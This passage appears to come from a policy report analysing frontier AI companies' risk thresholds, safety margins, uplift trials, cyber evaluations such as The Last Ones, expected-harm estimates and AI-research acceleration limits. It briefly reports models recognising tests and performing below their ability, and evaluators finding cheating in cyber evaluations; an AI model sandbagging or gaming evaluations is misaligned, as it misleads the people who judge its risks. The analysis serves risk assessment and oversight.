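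OpenAI was still using this form of margin in 2026, for cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. By 3 September, less than four weeks later, it had concluded that Astra did, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic took much longer to resolve its doubts about biology. In June 2026 it was still only "treating" its best model as over the lower biological threshold, and in September it judged that its newest model was actually over it.

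### Alerts and early retests

A company can also set an alert below the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has "alert thresholds" for each of its critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. The alert threshold has to be low enough that a model can't pass both it and the critical level between two full assessments.

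Google calls the gap between an alert and the critical level a "safety buffer" and gives no figure for it. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert. It may also update the alert if a model has reached it but is still far from the critical level and poses acceptable risks. Updating it is reasonable if the test behind the alert was too easy, but a company in a hurry to release a model could use this provision to postpone its response. Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, still included the alerts.

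A third form of margin is to retest after a set rise in capability. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a sixfold buffer. The company also retested after each fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

A sixfold buffer is large enough for a fourfold interval between tests if the buffer is also measured in effective compute. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 60 units. A sixfold buffer puts the alert at 10. A model that passes its test at 9 units is due for another at 36, which is still below 60. With a twofold buffer, the alert would be at 30, and a model that passed at 29 wouldn't be due for another test until 116, after the ability had appeared.

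Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer size. Anthropic also lengthened the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has no numerical trigger for retesting. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable. The European Commission's code still requires companies that sign it to retest early. They must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, based on, for example, time, training compute or the number of people with access.

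All three forms of margin are therefore still in use in December 2026, though Anthropic no longer attaches fixed numbers to its own.

### What ten failed attempts can rule out

Whether a company can rule out a crossing depends partly on how many times it runs a test. Suppose a model attempts a task n times and fails every time. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

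(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten failures therefore can't show that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time. That takes about 60 attempts. If a company's limit is 5% and it runs only ten attempts, no result can rule out that the model has crossed it, so a company that applied the rule consistently would have to add safeguards to every model it tested.

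Anterola and colleagues list success rates from a simulated attack on a computer network. They give a rate below 5% for models that failed all 10 or all 15 attempts, but the data only support upper limits of 26% for 10 attempts and 18% for 15.

The difference matters because real attackers can try again. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A model with that success rate would fail all ten attempts in a test about a third of the time.

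Even 59 failures support the calculated result only if the attempts are independent and the test brings out everything the model can do. If testers give the model too little time or poor tools, more attempts will make their estimate more precise, but it will still understate the model's ability. A confidence interval doesn't account for this error, which the Commission lists as a reason for a safety margin.

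### Uplift scores just below 2

Anthropic's uplift trials have the same problem. According to Anterola and colleagues, people scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a ratio of 2 as a warning signal. The samples were small, and Anthropic published no confidence interval for either figure.

The missing intervals could be wide. Suppose each trial had ten people per group, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 30% of the group's average. The relative standard error of the ratio would then be about 0.3 × √(2/10) = 13%. The table shows the consequences, assuming that the error is approximately normal on the log scale and that nothing else is known about the true uplift.

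| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured uplift | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| 90% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.3 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Chance that the true uplift is above 2 | 24% | 45% |
| People per group needed to show that it is below 2 | 55 | 2,100 |

These numbers depend on the invented group size and spread, but no realistic trial could distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that treats 1.97 as a pass has almost an even chance of being wrong. It would do better to set its alert low enough for an ordinary trial to distinguish it from 2, which would be about 1.8 with 55 people per group.

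The trend is no clearer than the individual results. Anthropic judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. This could be chance, or it could be because newer models sometimes recognise tests and may then perform below their ability. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn against reading the series as a steady approach to 2.

An uplift in scores also isn't the same as an uplift in the chance of causing harm, because a plan with twice the score can still fail from one serious mistake. The ratio has a ceiling too. If people without the model already earn 60% of the available points, people who use it can score at most 1.67 times as much, so a warning threshold set above that ratio can never be reached.

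### Three companies' biological thresholds

The biological thresholds of the three companies are nearly the same at the lower tier and quite different above it. In shortened form, they are:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background obtain and use non-novel weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at a severe scale |
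| Baseline for the lower tier | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Upper tier | Replaces scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop novel weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without human help | None |

All three lower tiers describe a model that helps someone without expert skills to cause mass harm by known means, but differences in their wording could lead to different results. Help for a trained biologist with no money would count more clearly under Google's threshold than under OpenAI's, because this person has few resources but isn't a novice. Google's threshold also refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do.

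Measured uplift can depend on the baseline. Suppose a person scores 20 on a task with the tools of 2021, 30 with the best AI models of 2023 and 45 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2.25 times against the 2021 baseline and 1.5 times against the 2023 baseline. Anthropic uses the models of 2023 as the baseline for its upper tier, so its figures for that tier aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

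The companies have also reached different conclusions about their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their leading models as over the lower tier since 2025, while Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google's lower tier. Without a shared test, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was less capable in biology or Google applied a stricter test.

In April 2026, Google added a "tracked" level below its critical one for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Google is the only one of the three companies with a formal biological tier for smaller attacks. A model could be well under a company's upper tier and still pose a catastrophic risk under the US state laws, whose threshold is just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

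### Why there is no common number

Anterola and colleagues, who worked with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tried to find a common minimum for all three companies, but concluded in July 2026 that the evidence for biology didn't support one. A regulator might therefore struggle to replace the lower tiers with one number, even if those tiers nearly agree.

No existing test meets all three of these conditions: it still leaves room for models to score higher, more than one company accepts it, and it covers the whole path from an idea to actual harm.

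| Test | Room for better scores | Accepted beyond one company | Covers the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions from the non-profit SecureBio | Yes, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22% | Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI both use it | No, mainly practical know-how |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No, models are near the top | Partly, OpenAI built it with an outside firm | No, mainly planning |
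| Anthropic's uplift trials | Yes | No, others can't repeat them | Nearly |

A threshold based on the virology questions would be easy to check, but the questions don't cover most of what an attacker has to do. The uplift trials are closer to the real danger, but only Anthropic could say whether a model had crossed a threshold based on them.

Historical evidence can inform risk estimates in cybersecurity, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm they would do are all guesses. Consulting more experts could make these guesses more consistent, but nobody could check them against outcomes.

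Anterola and colleagues also argue that some stages of an attack matter more than others. AI models already help a lot with the stages that depend on information, but less with those that depend on physical materials and hands-on skill. An attacker must get through every stage, so the difficult ones keep the overall chance of success low.

This argument works better for absolute risk than for uplift. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of completing the informational stages and a 1% chance of completing the rest, for an overall chance of 0.4%. A model that raises the 40% to 80% raises the overall chance to 0.8%. The increase is 0.4 percentage points, but the uplift is twofold, enough to trigger a signal like Anthropic's. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to limit the ratio or the increase before choosing a threshold.

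For the future, Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this problem by counting only uplift at the difficult stages. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in thousands of simulations. Safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a value chosen in advance, such as 2.

Using the 90th percentile builds in a safety margin, because a 10% chance of crossing the threshold is enough to trigger safeguards. With the 13% error invented for the earlier example, even Opus 4's result of 1.82 would have a 90th percentile of about 2.2. But nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates that the rule requires.

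### The price of a wide margin

The most direct drawback of acting early is that safeguards also block legitimate work. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, and ten of them intend serious harm. A filter that stops 99% of the ten and 2% of everyone else wrongly blocks about 20,000 people. If widening the filter to stop 99.9% of the ten means wrongly blocking 5% of everyone else, the company blocks about 30,000 more innocent people and stops, on average, only 0.09 more attackers. That may be worthwhile if a single attacker could start a pandemic, but some of those 30,000 people may be working on vaccines or outbreak detection.

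In May 2025, Anthropic aimed its first classifiers narrowly at long, connected sequences of help with a weapon, rather than single facts that anyone can look up. It admitted that they might still affect some legitimate questions. The June 2026 filters were much wider. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that Claude Fable 5 passed to an older, weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

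Companies can reduce this drawback by giving vetted users fuller access. Anthropic released the same model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. In May 2026, OpenAI started a programme for trusted developers of biological defences, described in its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. These schemes work best for people at established institutions. A student or a small laboratory in a poorer country may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

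A wide margin can also make a threshold less informative. Anthropic has treated its leading models as over its lower biological threshold since Opus 4, and OpenAI has done the same since GPT-5. Meanwhile, scores on SecureBio's virology questions rose from about 35% for Opus 4 to about 52% for GPT-5.5. The label "over the lower threshold" doesn't distinguish a model that might barely qualify from one far beyond the threshold.

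This doesn't matter much for turning on a fixed set of safeguards. Anthropic had more than a year of practice with Opus 4's early protections before it judged that a model had clearly crossed the threshold. But a company also needs to know when those safeguards are no longer enough, and for that it now has to rely on the upper threshold.

Models are also becoming harder to judge against the upper threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded the threshold to fit the danger it had in mind more closely. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for the general version.

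*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an essay from June 2026, points out that Anthropic was adding protections for the upper threshold before any model had crossed it. The essay therefore proposes formal warning levels between the two tiers, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. These levels would restore some of the lost information, but each would need a test that can distinguish it from its neighbours, and Anterola and colleagues couldn't find an adequate test for even one.

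*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, found that the evidence for the upper threshold was thin. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold, but they found that this verdict depended mostly on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons. Even if all three thought that a model fell short, up to 63% of similar experts could plausibly disagree. The reviewers also estimated that the human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They recommended more experts, more computing time for the model and an independent check of Anthropic's conclusion.

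## Cyber thresholds in April 2026: GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

A common minimum for the three companies is easier to design for cybersecurity than for biology, because cybersecurity has better tests and more data on past attacks. Two models from April 2026 show why a common minimum might be useful. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Both completed a simulated attack on a company network that no earlier model had finished. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a threshold for this kind of ability, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not.

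### One test, several scores

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the simulation, which it calls The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model may use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

Anterola and colleagues compare the two models at 2 completed runs out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 out of 10 for Mythos Preview. Other reports give different counts:

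| Report | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 | | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | |
| AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* attributes the rise for Mythos Preview to a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which Anthropic had given the institute. The differences for GPT-5.5 are harder to explain. Anterola and colleagues cite the system card for their figure of 2, but the web version lists 1.

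Ten runs per model are also too few to measure the gap between them. If the models were equally good and eight of their twenty runs succeeded, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 6 would happen by chance about 17% of the time. With AISI's counts of 3 and 6, the figure is 37%. Better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead comes from a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which its newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

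These percentages measure success on a simulated network, not against real companies. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack starts after someone has already gained access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Three companies, three kinds of wording

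Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds in the three companies' safety frameworks. In shortened form, they are:

| Company | Threshold | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Capability |
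| Google | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with no generative AI | Harm |
| Anthropic | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.0 of February 2026 | |

A model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google's. Suppose a model can automate whole attacks, but only 40 trusted organisations can use it. It has the capability OpenAI describes, regardless of who has access. But the additional expected harm, which Google's threshold considers, could still be small because few criminals would get access. Whether a model meets Google's threshold therefore depends partly on how the company releases it.

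OpenAI didn't need the AISI result to put GPT-5.5 in the High tier. OpenAI says it had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High, although neither had completed The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 also passed 14 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, where one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. The security lab Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, while GPT-5.4 solved 5. GPT-5.5's average success rate on them was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. Irregular thought the model might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and use of flaws, which is close to the wording of the High threshold.

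To check the Critical threshold, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a large computing budget to look for flaws in widely used, hardened software. The model found credible flaws, some of which it could partly control, but produced no working exploit of critical severity against software in its standard configuration. OpenAI therefore placed the model below Critical.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy described a category of models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, but left both the exact threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Jackson, Raman and colleagues noted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) that Anthropic did have cyber tiers elsewhere. Those tiers are in its Frontier Compliance Framework, so in April only the voluntary policy lacked a cyber threshold.

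Anterola and colleagues still found no cyber threshold in that policy in July. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High but below Critical that month, because they couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets without help. By September it had judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical. Google's framework and Anthropic's policy had no equivalent of the Critical tier in the July comparison, so the three companies had no shared wording for a model like Astra.

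### Safeguards with and without a threshold

Claude Mythos Preview, the model without a cyber threshold, was restricted more tightly than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partnership for sharing security information.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails on cyber requests. Security professionals can apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI checks their identity and purpose, then sets its filters to refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. The filters still block clearly malicious requests, including requests for help with credential theft.

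Anterola and colleagues point out that a common minimum would have triggered safeguards for both models. This might have changed little in April, since both models already had safeguards, but a common threshold would matter more later. In May, Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any cyber commitment in its scaling policy. To remove GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI would have had to explain why a model in its High tier no longer needed them.

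Competition can add to the pressure to open up access. According to Axios, Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, but GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, anyone would be able to download the equivalent of the April models by some time between August and November.

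### Turning the wordings into expected harm

To compare a capability threshold with a harm threshold, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm that a model with a given capability would cause. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, subtract one from the other and add up the differences:

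additional harm = Σ (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

They then multiply by a factor s for the release condition. Public access through a company's servers has s = 1, and the values for the other conditions are relative to that.

Their baseline is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide this among ten types of attack and guess how much a model like Mythos Preview would add to each. Three of the ten are:

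| Type of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Harm per success | Additional attempts with AI | Success rate of additional attempts | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing account details by phishing | 80 million | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover at large companies | 50,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.007 billion |

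For example, 10% of 50,000 is 5,000 additional attempts on large companies. If 60% succeed, based on the 6 completed runs out of 10, and each success costs $4 million, the additional harm is $12 billion.

The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year with public access. To bring this below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Anterola and colleagues chose $1 billion because it appears in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

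A common unit doesn't yet show whether a model meets Google's threshold, because Google gives no number for "severe scale". By the same method, public access to GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion. Both models would far exceed a threshold of $1 billion a year, but only Mythos Preview would exceed one of $60 billion.

### How much the estimate can bear

Almost every input is a guess. Anterola and colleagues call the numbers of attempts, success rates and release factors their own priors, starting assumptions that better evidence should replace. The $500 billion baseline comes from outside research, but its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result is proportional to the baseline. They also chose the figures for the ten types to add up to $500 billion.

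The conclusion about public access is more robust than the dollar estimate. With a baseline of $100 billion, the additional harm is still $13.6 billion. Even if the baseline were only the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, the same proportions would give about $2.3 billion.

A bigger problem is that the estimate barely depends on the test. The calculation still gives $49.9 billion for a model that completed none of its ten runs, because it assumes large increases in phishing, simple malware and other common crimes regardless of the test result. These crimes make up 73% of the total for Mythos Preview. By this calculation, a public model would have been about 50 times over the $1 billion line before any model finished The Last Ones, so the estimate doesn't justify using the first completed run as the trigger.

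The success rate for attacks on large companies is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues also estimated it by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gave 8.4% instead of 60%. They left the sevenfold difference unresolved. The lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

Some assumptions raise the estimate and others lower it. It leaves out defensive uses of AI, although models that find flaws can also help companies fix them. Anterola and colleagues calculated that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defenders prevented half of the additional common crime, and to about $18 billion if they prevented all of it.

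The table's total could also be too low, because it counts only the additional attempts and leaves out any benefit the model gives existing criminals. The general formula allows for such a benefit. If existing attackers reached the same success rates as the additional ones in the six common and mid-level types of attack, the total would be about $164 billion. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that a single autonomous system might launch far more attacks than a human group could.

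The comparison with California's law is the weakest part because the law's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes.

The same inputs give a different result for single disasters. Only two of the ten attack types average more than $1 billion in damage per success, and the model would add about one success of either type every 380 years. Attacks through a supplier's software average $500 million, and the model would add about one every three years. If a tenth of those exceeded $1 billion, the yearly chance of an additional billion-dollar incident would be around 4%. That is a serious risk, but a reader who saw only the $67.9 billion figure might think the legal limit had been passed 68 times. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

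Crime statistics probably couldn't answer the question, because an additional $67.9 billion would be a 14% rise on the central estimate of the baseline, and researchers don't know the baseline to within a factor of two.

### Release conditions as part of the threshold

The release condition affects the estimate far more than the test result does. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the figures are:

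| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.1–9% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect different kinds of attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting keeps out nearly all low-skilled criminals but few government hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

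On these figures, GPT-5.5 with safety filters would add about $33 billion a year in harm, roughly a hundred times as much as Mythos Preview with vetted users, even though GPT-5.5 is the less capable model. The factors are guesses, so the ratio could easily be far off. But a threshold that considers only capability would rank Mythos Preview as the more harmful release.

This is a good reason to write the release condition into the threshold. For example, a company could promise that a model which completes the simulated attack will go only to vetted users until an outside auditor confirms that exposure is below 1.5%. The auditor would need to measure several things, which Anterola and colleagues combine as follows:

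s = access × retained capability × speed × missed detection + leakage

Suppose 10% of attackers get past the vetting, the filters leave 80% of the model's useful ability, usage limits halve the number of attacks and monitoring misses 30% of them. Then s is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.2%, which is below 1.5%. If stolen accounts and weights add another 0.5%, the total is 1.7% and the safeguards are not enough. No company has published all the measurements needed for this calculation, and the 1.5% figure depends on the baseline. It would be about 7% with a baseline of $100 billion and 0.7% with $1 trillion.

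### Any completed run, at a fixed budget

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would require a company to add safeguards once its model completes The Last Ones at all, using up to 100 million tokens and a fixed harness (the software that lets a model use tools and act). They don't use the dollar estimate for this minimum. They also want higher thresholds for finding flaws without help and for breaking into hardened targets.

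They prefer a yes-or-no result to a set success rate because no model had completed the simulation before 2026. A company could keep arguing over whether the limit should be 5% or 10%, but it can't easily deny that its model took over the whole network. They also rejected Cybench, a popular set of hacking challenges, because the best models already solve about 93% of it.

The proposal would have covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4, which OpenAI already treated as High. OpenAI could have kept its stricter threshold, and Anthropic would have gained a threshold it lacked.

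The computing budget has to be fixed because it can decide the result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A company that stopped every run at 20 million could therefore have reported zero completions for both April models. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. One recent model could reliably handle cyber tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about four hours when it had 50 million.

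A fixed token budget makes companies' results comparable, but attackers can use more tokens. AISI found that results were still improving at 100 million tokens. If the price of tokens halved every year, the money that buys 100 million today would buy 800 million in three years, and a model that was safe at the official budget might be unsafe at the larger budget criminals could afford. A regulator could raise the budget regularly and test at both the old and new budgets for a while, so that results remain comparable.

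The rule would also have to specify which version of a model to test. Mythos Preview went from 3 completed runs to 6 between checkpoints, and a less capable model could go from 0 to 1 after the company finished its official test.

### A statistical safeguard that does nothing

Anterola and colleagues worry that a single lucky run could trigger the threshold. They therefore add a condition: the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate must be above zero. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for small numbers of trials. For ten runs at 95% confidence, it gives:

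| Completed runs | Lower bound | Upper bound | Above 0? | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31% | No | No |
| 1 | 0.25% | 45% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2.5% | 56% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 6.7% | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 26% | 88% | Yes | Yes |

One success in ten runs gives a lower bound of 0.0025, so a single lucky run still triggers the rule. The same is true for any number of runs, because a model that succeeds even once can't have a true success rate of zero. Requiring a lower bound above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one completed run.

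To guard against luck, a regulator could require a lower bound above 5%, which takes three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would then be over the threshold by AISI's May count, but not by the counts of OpenAI or Anterola and colleagues.

The stricter condition would usually miss a model with a true success rate of 20%, though, because such a model would complete three or more of ten runs only 32% of the time. Requiring at least one completed run would catch it 89% of the time. If missing a dangerous model is worse than adding safeguards too early, the one-run rule is better, and its supporters should defend it for that reason.

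More runs would reduce both kinds of error. With 60 runs, a lower bound above 5% requires eight completions, and a model with a 20% success rate would reach that about 93% of the time. But each test could use up to 6 billion tokens.

Every company would need to use the same number of runs, whichever rule a regulator chose. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and a 14% chance in three. Anterola and colleagues want companies to fix the number in advance, but they don't propose one.

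Someone would also have to check how the model succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If one run is enough to trigger safeguards, a model that finishes because of a fault in the test environment could wrongly count as crossing the threshold.

### Bayesian networks as an alternative

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different approach in January 2026, three months before the two releases. They criticise companies for treating a model as risky above a threshold and safe below it, and for using vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few companies have tried numerical thresholds. The start-up Magic set one at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI framework set one at a doubling of productivity on key cyber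 tasks, but OpenAI later removed that threshold.

Jackson and colleagues instead propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that lead into it. When new evidence about one variable arrives, a computer updates the rest. They sketch a network for phishing that includes how well AI writes, how good email filters are and whether an employee opens the message.

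Suppose 60% of companies have strong filters that let through 5% of AI-written phishing emails, and 40% have weak filters that let through half. Then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 23% of the emails arrive. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised emails. At that rate, about 12% of the emails would succeed. If new data showed that 80% of companies had strong filters, the success rate would fall to about 8%.

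An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from an outcome to its likely cause. Under the original assumptions, if an email arrived, there is an 87% chance that the company had weak filters, because those companies account for 0.2 of the 0.23 probability of an email arriving. The analyst can use this to see which defence would reduce the risk most.

A network has two advantages over the expected-harm estimate. It can include defence from the start instead of setting it to zero, and it gives ranges of probability, whereas Anterola and colleagues have so far given single figures. Jackson and colleagues also want more attention paid to ordinary attacks that AI makes cheaper. The Last Ones measures something quite different from phishing, so a threshold tied only to that test could miss much of the harm that worries both groups.

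But a network needs even more data, and Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative ones. Experts would have to supply many of the probabilities, and some of the industry reports they might rely on come from firms that sell protection against the same threats. The network would also need constant updating. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and both April models then beat that faster trend.

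A company using a network would also need a yes-or-no line. If the network showed a 12% chance that a model's cyber risk was intolerable, the company would still have to decide whether 12% was enough to restrict access. Jackson and colleagues accept that someone must specify which results lead to which actions, and that society should decide what is intolerable. The practical advantage of "any completed run" is that a company about to release a model can apply it now. A network could later help a regulator decide whether that line is in the right place.

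## AI that speeds up AI research: a twofold, a fivefold and an unnumbered threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Unlike a cyberattack, faster research isn't itself a harm, but new models could arrive faster than defenders can adapt, and people could lose control of research they no longer understand. Nobody has seen this happen, so Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' limits on the speed of progress rather than estimating expected harm as they did for cyberattacks. Anthropic's limit is twice the normal speed, OpenAI's is five times and Google DeepMind's has no number, so a model can be over the strictest threshold and well under a common minimum.

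### The three wordings

In shortened form, the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote are:

| | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Twice the baseline | Five times the baseline | "substantially accelerating" |
| Baseline | The rate expected without significant AI contributions to research | The rate in 2024 | "historical rates" |
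| Duration | One year | "several months" | Not stated |
| Role of AI | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling | The model causes the improvement | The model has helped to accelerate AI development |

Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that its threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In its example, training compute normally triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in total. Two years at that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means making that gain in one year. The threshold also applies if Anthropic expects the doubling, so the company doesn't have to wait for the year to end.

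OpenAI's threshold is the Critical tier for self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this tier if it produces a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time an equivalent step took in 2024, or if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". In either case, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google ties its threshold to a level of security.

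The wording of these thresholds may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI considered the Preparedness Framework out of date, but the company still used the High and Critical tiers when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's summary of its May update mentions no change to its AI research threshold.

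### One extra year of progress

Anterola and colleagues argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can be equivalent. Suppose that capability grows exponentially at a normal rate r₀. A developer that moves k times as fast for t years ends up ahead of the normal trend by a factor of

e^(k·r₀·t) / e^(r₀·t) = e^((k − 1)·r₀·t)

This is the same as (k − 1) × t extra years of normal progress. For the two thresholds, with "several months" taken to mean three, the results are:

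- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 extra year
- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3/12 of a year = 1 extra year

The result is the same if capability grows in a straight line. In Anthropic's example, a developer at double speed gains a factor of 81 in a year instead of 9, and a developer at five times the normal speed gains a factor of about 15.6 in three months instead of 1.7. Both end up further ahead than at normal speed by a factor of 9.

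If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold allows (5 − 1) × 6/12 = 2 extra years, twice as much as Anthropic's. The derivation also assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the average for 2018 to 2024, the period Anthropic used as the baseline in its policy until version 3.0. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as that average, OpenAI's threshold allows 1.5 extra years even if "several months" means three.

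Equal amounts of extra progress don't make the thresholds interchangeable. The following table assumes that progress is normal before and after each period of faster progress:

| Faster progress | Extra years of progress | Doubles progress over a year? | Five times as fast for three months? |
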